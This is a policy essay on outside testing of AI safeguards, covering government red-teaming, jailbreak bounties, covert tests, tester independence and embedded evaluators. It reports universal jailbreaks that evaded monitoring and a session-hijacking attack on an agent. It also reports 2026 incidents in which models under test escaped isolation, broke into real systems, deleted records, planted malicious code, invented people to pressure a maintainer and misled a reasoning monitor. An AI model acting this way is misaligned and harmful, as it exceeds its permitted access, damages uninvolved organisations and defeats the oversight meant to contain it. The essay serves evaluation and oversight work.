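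AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or further training its classifiers. AISI also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, and OpenAI used them to measure and improve the system.

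Some of the faults lay in how OpenAI had connected the parts of the product. Certain settings let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. A developer could test the classifier thoroughly and still miss this kind of gap, because the text never reaches the classifier. AISI found these faults because it tested the whole product as well as its components.

By the end of this period, AISI could still find universal attacks that evaded the full system, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have allowed it to detect and eventually ban a real attacker. That is reasonable for an attacker using one account, but one who spread the attempts over many accounts would be harder to catch, a weakness OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere.

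OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into other tests of its biological safeguards over three campaigns. AISI therefore probably helped most by combining biosecurity knowledge, attacking skill and inside access, not just by adding hours. That access makes the results harder to apply to ordinary attackers, who would not know how the safeguards work or be able to read the monitors' reasoning.

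The details of these results come from OpenAI, including the statement that the AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic both provided non-public tools and information about their safeguards, but it refers readers to the companies for the findings.

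Working with OpenAI that summer, CAISI tested whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The results are not evidence about biological misuse. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with other weaknesses in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

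The two vulnerabilities looked harmless at first. OpenAI says CAISI initially thought nobody could exploit them, while CyberScoop attributes that judgment to OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI took part in the work, so its account is probably more reliable. Either way, the danger became clear only because CAISI kept working on flaws it could have listed as minor. A test with a short deadline might well have ended before then.

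NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, says OpenAI and Anthropic have both described concrete security improvements resulting from CAISI's joint work with AISI. NIST is describing the success of its own program, but OpenAI's account supports the claim in some detail.

### Bounties and a covert test

A bounty can draw on more people than a government team has, and it costs little if nobody succeeds. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested an unreleased version of its constitutional classifiers, which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran the program with HackerOne, which organizes bug bounties, and admitted people by invitation only so that it could respond to submissions quickly.

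The program ended in May 2025. On May 22 Anthropic announced that participants would move on to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4, without saying how many people had taken part, how long they had spent, what they had found or what it had paid them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how seriously the program tested the classifiers.

A top prize of $25,000 is low pay for the amount of work a bounty can involve. If the 2025 program had attracted 3,000 hours of work, as Anthropic's bounty for its early classifiers did, and paid one full prize, participants would have earned an average of about $8 an hour. Skilled specialists can earn far more from ordinary security work, so a bounty depends on people who enjoy the challenge or are confident of winning.

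Anthropic also limited who could take part, first inviting researchers from its earlier program and letting others apply if they had relevant experience. This gave the company some control over who learned about an unreleased safeguard, but excluded people with unusual ideas and no track record. Anthropic partly made up for this by accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks could extract information about biological threats.

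Companies can't prepare for a covert test. On November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four chatbots. The test concerned explosives and the power grid, not biology or software flaws, so it is evidence about whether these companies' safeguards work in general. It does not measure the protections that apply to a virologist or a security researcher.

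The companies objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots' answers with web search results. This is a strong objection to any claim of uplift but a weaker defense of the safeguards, because a safeguard has failed when a chatbot gives an answer that the company's own rules forbid, even if the information was easy to find.

The companies also objected that GAO had used older models and that the source of the details was unclear. The test can prove less about newer models, but its results still matter for as long as people can use the older ones. The source of the details matters because a chatbot may simply repeat technical details that a tester put into the question, which makes its answer look more helpful than it was.

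### Missed faults and scores that don't compare

The clearest examples of faults that a developer had missed come from the 2025 government tests. OpenAI describes the two vulnerabilities CAISI found as novel, and it changed its product, enforcement and classifiers in response to AISI's reports. The GPT-6.2 Astra case is less certain, because OpenAI itself observed a weakness in the same model. FAR.AI built its breaks largely from publicly known techniques, so Google and xAI could have found many of them with similar tests.

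The documented fixes came mostly from tests in which the developer and the testers shared results privately and then retested. That arrangement makes repairs easier, but companies also have more reason to publicize a collaboration that ended in a repair than one that ended in a disagreement. OpenAI lists the kinds of changes it made after AISI's reports, but not how many of the reported faults remained.

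The scores can't be combined into one ranking of models, even within biology, because different tests favor different models. When SecureBio repeated its BioTIER test on Gemini 3.1 Pro on July 2, the model refused a somewhat larger share of the hazardous prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did in SecureBio's separate test. But FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks on Gemini that same week and none on GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later.

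The choice of requests probably explains much of this apparent contradiction. BioTIER includes dual-use questions that a developer may have decided to answer for everyone. FAR.AI chose requests with little or no legitimate use and then disguised them, and its totals also cover four fields besides biology. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore answer more borderline questions than Gemini while protecting the most dangerous information better. A hospital choosing a model for its researchers and a government worried about terrorists would have good reason to rank the two differently.

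## The argument for outside testing and the objections to each premise

Outside testers have found faults that developers missed, but this alone doesn't show that developers should invite them in. A test can cost more than it is worth, or do harm of its own. The case for outside testing has four premises:

1. Developers have reasons to release a model, and may search its safeguards for faults too little.
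2. Outsiders bring knowledge or methods that the developer lacks.
3. Their findings arrive while the developer can still change something.
4. The dangers and costs of the testing are smaller than the risk it removes.

If these are true, qualified outsiders should test a developer's safeguards in addition to the developer's own testing.

The argument for outside testing requires that outsiders find something the developer missed, that they find it in time, and that the tests do more good than harm. Outsiders might find something new because the developer stopped looking too soon or because it didn't know where to look, and either reason is enough. A critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of the three premises, and can refute the third by showing that the testing is too dangerous or expensive.

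Few people dispute that outsiders may test safeguards if the developer is willing and the test is reasonably safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic already invite testers. A stronger claim is that the law should require outside testing. Someone could accept all four premises and still oppose such a law, for example because there are too few qualified testers for every developer to comply.

### Whether developers search hard enough

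Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" at a 2024 workshop described on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make a milder criticism in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defense think tank RUSI. They think speed and commercial pressure can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots.

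A developer also has less to lose from a catastrophe than everyone else combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of testing would cost $20 million in delayed sales and lower the chance of a catastrophe from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would cost the company $50 billion, which is everything it has, the extra month is worth $5 million to it on average, so it releases the model. If the catastrophe would cost society $5 trillion, the month is worth $500 million to society. A careful and honest company can therefore stop testing too early if it counts only its own losses.

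Those losses are still large, and developers often act on their own faults and publish them. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 had lost some resistance to jailbreaks during development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it slowed its training and held back its largest planned run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after incidents of its own, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. A company that cared only about release dates would not have slowed or suspended training. But the developers already knew about these faults, and the premise concerns faults they haven't looked for.

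Evidence on how hard developers look for problems is older and mostly comes from capability evaluations. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, describes cybersecurity tests that led Meta to conclude that a model lacked dangerous skills. When other researchers repeated the tests and worked harder to draw out the model's abilities, its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, though the post accepts that the model wasn't dangerous. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had got 0.51. Both errors favored the developer, because a model that looks weaker seems to need fewer safeguards. The errors don't prove a motive, since a team short of time or skill would make the same ones, but an outside test would help in either case.

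A more recent case supports both sides. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic (2026) later explained that this search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR's planned investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew its July judgment that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models.

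Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse, but it discovered that its first search had been incomplete only when it had to prepare its records for someone else. A modest form of the premise seems right, namely that developers can be honest about the faults they find and still stop looking too early.

### What outsiders know that developers don't

A developer can hire biologists and penetration testers, and its own staff will know the product better than outside testers do. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's internal AI red team, told the 2024 workshop that knowing a product well helps testers understand how it could do harm. Hurel and colleagues also note that developers' own testers can see more of the system.

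Some knowledge can't be obtained by hiring experts, because governments classify it. AISI says that state testers have a unique ability to use national security information in their evaluations. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* makes the same point about national institutes, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

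For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group has the materials for a weapon but keeps failing at one step. A government tester could check whether a model helps with that step. The company's own biologists would have no reason to test that step more closely than a hundred others. The tester might be able to tell the developer which answers to block but not why, so the developer would have to take the advice on trust.

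Only government testers and the few private testers who work with them have classified knowledge, so other outsiders have to offer better methods or wider experience. A firm that tests several companies' models can see which safeguards fail in the same way, which no single developer can observe. New methods can also expose weaknesses that a developer testing only with known techniques could easily miss. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced on its blog an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

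But an outside firm whose staff trained at the same companies and use the same tools may add little more than extra hours of testing. Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, told the workshop that there was no clear framework for showing which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas. The premise is true of only some outside testers, so the argument supports testing only by those who are qualified.

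### Whether the findings arrive in time

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a new model, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. If it finds a serious fault on the third day, the developer may already have a launch date and customers waiting, and Irregular can report the fault but can't stop the release.

An outside test can still be useful when the tester has no veto, as long as the developer has time to act on the results. OpenAI supplied a repaired GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported the missing refusals. A developer can also adjust a classifier or suspend accounts after launch, so even a late finding about a closed model has some value.

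Finding a weakness after release is much less useful when the model is open-weight, because people already have copies that the developer can't change. In October, AISI reported that filtering training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo its effect. Developers need to learn about that kind of weakness before release.

Short deadlines also make the test less reliable. AISI has warned that evaluations with small computing budgets can understate a model's cyber capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). By contrast, METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR. But that investigation concerns damage already done, so it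 doesn't delay a launch.

The objection about time pressure is strongest when outside testers get no access until three days before launch. Developers could reduce that pressure by inviting them earlier. Classifiers and account rules often carry over from one model to the next, so testers can attack a prototype months ahead, as AISI did with OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. They could then use the final days to check that the new model hasn't lost a protection its predecessor had.

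### The accidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, models under test attacked organizations that had nothing to do with the testing. Some of these attacks began in simulations that Irregular had built for AI developers. One simulation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's confidential database. Irregular invented a name for the company, but it matched a real internet domain. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In a handful of runs they attacked the real site, and some got into its database.

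Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic counts four incidents involving its own models, with different victims. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. According to a commentary in SC Media, two of the organizations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything until it told them.

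Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate was similarly low, with its first three incidents involving six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 such tests before a release would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident.

AISI had a separate accident between July 25 and 28, which it disclosed in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the attempts, models took 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most seriously, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the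 maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 left the exercise in nine of its 43 attempts, a far higher rate than in Irregular's tests. The nine cases weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI's setup also made this behavior more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the exercise, and AISI had not told the models to use the internet only for downloading tools.

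OpenAI had an accident in July that involved no outside testers. Its models escaped from an isolated in-house evaluation through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

| | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Closed, but the models escaped |
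| Whose models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Known effects | Intrusions into real systems, including deleted records | A failed attempt to plant malicious code | An intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems |

Outsiders were therefore not the common cause. Each test involved giving a capable model with reduced safeguards an attack to carry out. A developer that did all its testing in-house would have to take the same risk. OpenAI had isolated its evaluation from the internet, and its models still got out.

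This doesn't prove that outsiders are as safe as a developer's own staff. Nobody has published how many comparable tests each group runs, so their accident rates can't be compared. A shared contractor can also spread one mistake across several customers, none of which controls the test environment, but one repair then protects all of them.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much the models were to blame. Irregular says its incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could break in. Anthropic is more critical of Mythos 5. When its researchers reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreated scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30%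 for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Irregular's error made the attacks possible, but Anthropic had supplied a model unusually likely to carry them out. Anthropic's own checks before release hadn't shown that the model could misbehave this severely.

All of these accidents happened during capability evaluations, but the argument here is about tests of safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, so testing a finished product carries much less of this risk. Testers who ask a model about virology also don't have to connect it to the internet. Testing a cybersecurity model's own refusals with its classifiers off is harder to justify, because the tester needs an agent that can attack real systems if it gets out. The benefits of the first two kinds of test probably outweigh the dangers, but the benefits of the third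 do only if the tester can contain the model.

### What testers and developers changed

AISI stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. In August it promised tighter network controls, monitoring that could block actions during a test, and checks that each task had a solution within the rules. Models would not have internet access by default, and staff would have to justify granting it. On October 1 it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By then it had also reported on unauthorized attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out entirely in simulations, which are a safer way to study the same behavior.

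Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, and briefly paused its own. By August 31 it had resumed outside testing with new safeguards, according to Reuters. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run an unreleased model without its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and of when testers must stop.

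OpenAI applied similar controls to its own staff. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused research-cluster work that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each workload before letting it resume, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

Cutting off internet access entirely would make some tests less informative. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is. Monitoring is also difficult because the models are supposed to attack something, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled. One that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from the model's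 reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting where a model can connect. If it may contact only the simulated network and a short list of download sites, the system can block any other connection without judging whether the model is acting maliciously. This wouldn't stop a model that found an unknown flaw in the barrier, as OpenAI's did, but it would address the simpler failures at Irregular and AISI.

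SC Media's commentary adds that testers should keep a dated record of every run, including the network rules, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. A tester that later discovers a faulty setup could then tell each customer whether the fault affected their tests. The commentary recommends that contracts require this notice even if the tester found the fault during another customer's test.

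### Leaked findings and stolen access

A successful test of safeguards produces instructions for getting around them. Anyone who obtained the report before the developer fixed the fault could use it, and some of the model's answers might remain dangerous even after the fix. Testers can limit these risks by publishing only the model version, the hours they spent and the seriousness of what they found, and keeping the technique and the harmful answers in a restricted annex. FAR.AI did something similar when it gave unredacted transcripts only to the affected companies.

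Readers can't check the evidence behind the public summary, but a second qualified reviewer with access to the annex could confirm that the summary is accurate without spreading the details much further.

Testers' access may also be worth stealing, particularly if it is to a version without safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone published the full model on a file-sharing network. In April 2026 unauthorized users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor's access, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* says this happened the day Project Glasswing launched. Neither account establishes that the contractor was testing the model, but a tester's login could be misused in the same way.

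A developer can't recall a stolen copy of its model the way it can cancel a stolen login. A tester who attacks safeguards usually only needs to send requests to different versions of the model, so the developer can keep every version on its own servers.

### The RUSI framework for secure access

Hurel and colleagues developed a framework that matches each kind of access to the risks it creates. They drew on three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts, and Google supported the work. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who examine closed models, but not government regulators. The table shows some of its ratings.

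| What the tester can reach | Example | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests | The model's replies and refusals | Jailbreaks |
| The model's internals, read only | Its parameters | Theft, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Further training, removal of safety controls | Tampering, jailbreaks, use for real harm, access that outlasts the test |
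| Evaluation data and results | Known weaknesses and defenses | Accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | The servers that run the model | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |

The ratings are expert judgments, not measured accident rates, and the authors call them indicative. They still show why a request for "full access" is too broad. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous questions doesn't need permission to change its parameters.

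The framework recommends giving testers only the access their task requires and making that access expire automatically. Developers would screen testers' staff, log their sessions and require hardware security keys. For the most sensitive work, testers would use a secure environment that prevents them from exporting the model. Contracts would require testers to destroy data afterward and report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

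Some of these controls could weaken a test. A researcher may need additional access to follow up a surprising result, so developers could agree in advance on a quick way to request it. Strict vetting may also exclude someone with an unusual method. This is harder to avoid when the test uses a version of the model without safeguards, though a vetted tester could try the excluded person's idea for them.

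The framework appeared two months before the July accidents and largely leaves out the danger they exposed, which is that models can misbehave by themselves. It concentrates on people who abuse or mishandle access. For a model with tools and a network connection, its matrix rates the risks of jailbreaks and lingering access but marks real-world harm as not applicable. A tester could follow every recommendation about passwords and staff and still let a model attack a third party's website. The authors intend to revise the matrix as evidence accumulates, and the most urgent addition is the risk of harm from models acting by themselves.

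### Scarce experts and false assurance

Outside testing also takes specialists' time away from other safety work, such as improving DNA screening. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. Developers change their safeguards more often than that, so even a government institute can't examine every change. Chowdhury has called for more training of evaluators, but this will take years. In the meantime, automated tools can repeat known attacks, which leaves specialists free to look for new ones in the most dangerous models.

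A less visible drawback is false assurance, when people trust a product more than its test results justify. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation can establish a lower limit on what a model can do. If the model completes a task, it has the ability, but if it fails, someone might still get it to succeed with another method. Similarly, if testers fail to get past a product's safeguards, someone else might still find a way.

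The harm comes from what the developer does after a clean result. In this invented example, one release in five has a serious hidden fault, and careful monitoring after release prevents half the harm from such faults. A good outside test finds 70% of the faults, a poor one finds 30%, and the developer fixes every fault found. The table gives the expected harm on a scale where 100 means every release has an unmonitored fault.

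| | Monitoring continues | Developer drops monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 10 | 20 |
| Poor test | 7 | 14 |
| Good test | 3 | 6 |

With monitoring in place, even the poor test helps. But if the developer stops monitoring because of the result, expected harm rises from 10 to 14, which is worse than having no outside test. The good test still leaves the developer better off if it stops monitoring, though it would do better to continue. In this example, a test has to find more than half of the faults to make up for the lost monitoring. A developer's own tests can create the same false confidence, as Meta's did when they missed most of what its model could do.

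## What makes a tester independent and qualified, and who sets the terms

People tend to trust a test more when someone outside the company ran it, so it matters who the tester is. "Outside" only means that the developer doesn't employ the tester. The tester must also be skilled enough to find weaknesses and free to report them, and a tester can have one of these qualities without the other. A former OpenAI engineer might know exactly where to attack a model but hesitate to embarrass old friends, while an academic with no ties to the industry might lack the skill to get past the first classifier.

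### Five questions about independence

A developer that chooses its own testers can drop one whose findings embarrass it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the tester's worry in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?" Even if every evaluator reports everything they find, those who find least will end up doing most of the testing if developers keep rehiring them.

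Who pays a tester is a separate question from who chooses it, because a developer can choose a tester it doesn't pay. According to NPR, METR accepts no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free use of their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed in July 2025 that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single company could then punish a critic by withholding payment. But the Forum is the developers' own body, so someone else would have to decide who gets the grants.

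The third question is what the tester may see. Secrecy is useful to both sides, partly because a developer that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) that kept the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. After both sides approved the code, AVERI sent encrypted prompts into a sealed computing environment that also held Google's model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the run. It gave Google the results in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how Gemini performed.

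Control over publication became the main dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

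Some redaction is necessary, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. But the same facts can be both the company's trade secrets and evidence of danger, so a right to redact is much safer if the tester can state that a redaction affects the conclusions.

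Other business between a tester and a developer can matter more than the fee for the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm earns $500,000 for testing a developer's safeguards and $20 million a year from helping customers use the developer's products. If a harsh report carries even a 5% chance of losing one year of the larger business, it costs the firm $1 million on average, twice what it earned from the test. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum terms in a September open letter from a group of evaluators and researchers: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business with each other, and no payment should depend on the findings.

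### Three parts of being qualified

A safeguard test in biology or cybersecurity needs people who know the subject, people who can attack an AI system, and an organization that can keep dangerous material secure. Without a virologist, testers can't tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible. If none of them is a skilled attacker, they may report that a safeguard held when they didn't know how to attack it effectively, as the gap between expert and random attacks in FAR.AI's results suggests. Even a group with both kinds of expertise creates a new danger if it stores successful jailbreaks on an ordinary laptop, where they could be stolen.

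No one person needs all three. A biosecurity group could write the questions and judge the answers while a red-teaming firm attacks the safeguards, and both could work on servers that the developer secures. Responsibility for the conclusion can't be divided this way, so the report should record who made each judgment.

The right balance between skill and independence also depends on what the test is for. The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. A developer does little harm by paying a virologist to fill a gap in its knowledge, as long as nobody presents her work as independent confirmation.

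Demanding complete independence would leave very few testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. METR, for example, shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with other AI company staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

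Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, so the bank can't immediately hire them as a reward for leniency, which is the most obvious way to reward it. A similar rule for AI evaluators, with public disclosure of remaining ties, would be more practical than excluding everyone with ties to developers, because most experts would remain available. Friendships would still be a problem, and disclosure would only let readers take the possible bias into account.

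### Four testers and one person with an account

| Tester | Who chose it | What it could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, testing OpenAI's models | OpenAI, by agreement | Versions with some or all biology safeguards removed | OpenAI controls the time allowed |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Systems and staff, with access like an employee's | Other business with Anthropic |
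| AISI | The British government, with developers' consent | Unreleased models and safeguards | Developers can decline the next test |
| GAO | Itself, on behalf of Congress | Chatbots open to the public | No view of separate safeguards |
| A researcher with an ordinary account | Herself | The product she pays for | The developer can ban her |

SecureBio does well on method and publication. It chose its own tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, published the fault it found, and reviewed its work against AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about the terms of a test and conflicts of interest. Its weak point has been the time available for testing. For GPT-6 Astra, the September model, OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, according to NPR, and it had to cut the scope of its work. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at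 least 20.

SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 weekdays, but it had the updated versions for only the last week. AEF-1 didn't give SecureBio the power to insist on 20 days in either case, but it did let readers see how short the tests were. A developer that cuts a test to four days has some reason to dislike having that published.

A government institute needs no fees from developers and can draw on secret intelligence. AISI still depends on developers' consent for access, so a company that disliked one report could offer less next time. Its government also has interests beyond safety, and is accepting model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for its new AI Biosecurity Lab. AISI has mostly left it to the companies to publish what it found in their safeguards, which may be a condition of access to them.

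GAO gave up that kind of access by testing covertly, so no company could delay its report or bargain over the wording. But testing only the public product couldn't have exposed the missing layer that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and it leaves no chance to retest a repair before release. Covert tests check the safeguards customers get, and invited tests complement them by showing why those safeguards work or fail.

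### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded assessment* gives outsiders access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

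Neither assessment tested safeguards against misuse by customers. Testers can do much of that testing remotely, but inside access would add more where safeguards depend on people. For example, an embedded evaluator could check whether staff review flagged accounts on time, or whether an application for verified access gets the scrutiny the company promises.

On September 18, Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The work includes testing safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's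 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Accenture therefore appears to fail the open letter's test on commercial ties. A favorable report from Accenture should count for less, and an unfavorable one for more, than the same report from a tester with no other business at stake. The ties don't make Faculty's staff incompetent or dishonest, and a large company can keep people in Anthropic's offices for years, which METR, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, would find difficult.

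Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for access or reporting, and says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic is also discussing a pilot with METR, which METR would pay for with its own money. A second evaluator with the right to examine the same systems and publish its own conclusions would do a lot to offset Accenture's conflict of interest.

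Charnock and colleagues propose terms for such work. Evaluators should be able to see what senior internal staff doing similar work can see, and the developer should explain any refusal. Evaluators should remain in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not ones that are merely embarrassing. Serious concerns that management leaves unresolved would go to the board or a similar body, and in extreme cases to the government.

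Continuous presence can weaken evaluators' independence, since people who share an office for a year tend to become colleagues. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having staff who work elsewhere review the findings. Confidential access to employees is harder to arrange. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

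The hardest term to settle may be an exit clause that would let a developer block a report but still require it to tell the public that an assessment took place. More developers might agree to assessments on those terms. Readers could also learn something from a blocked report. If a company publishes four reports and blocks the fifth, they will assume the fifth was bad, but they won't know what was wrong or whether anyone fixed it. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers can't block findings, which is the better rule for any company that wants credit for being independently examined.

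A developer can influence a report even without a veto, especially if the tester depends on invitations from developers. METR and Redwood said that they edited the structure and tone of their OpenAI report after the company's comments, and that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators affected their judgment as they wrote.

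### Testing without an invitation

A virologist can buy an ordinary subscription and test the model's refusals without being invited. She is also the easiest tester to stop, because a monitoring system that detects hundreds of hazardous questions from one account has little way to distinguish measuring the safeguards from trying to defeat them.

The terms she accepted may forbid the research anyway. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, an Italian report from March 2024, covers an open letter that objected to such terms. At that time, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research on such weaknesses. Enforcement varied, but the companies could close a researcher's account or sue her, and they had no formal process for her to justify her work or appeal. Losing the account could also end her other research.

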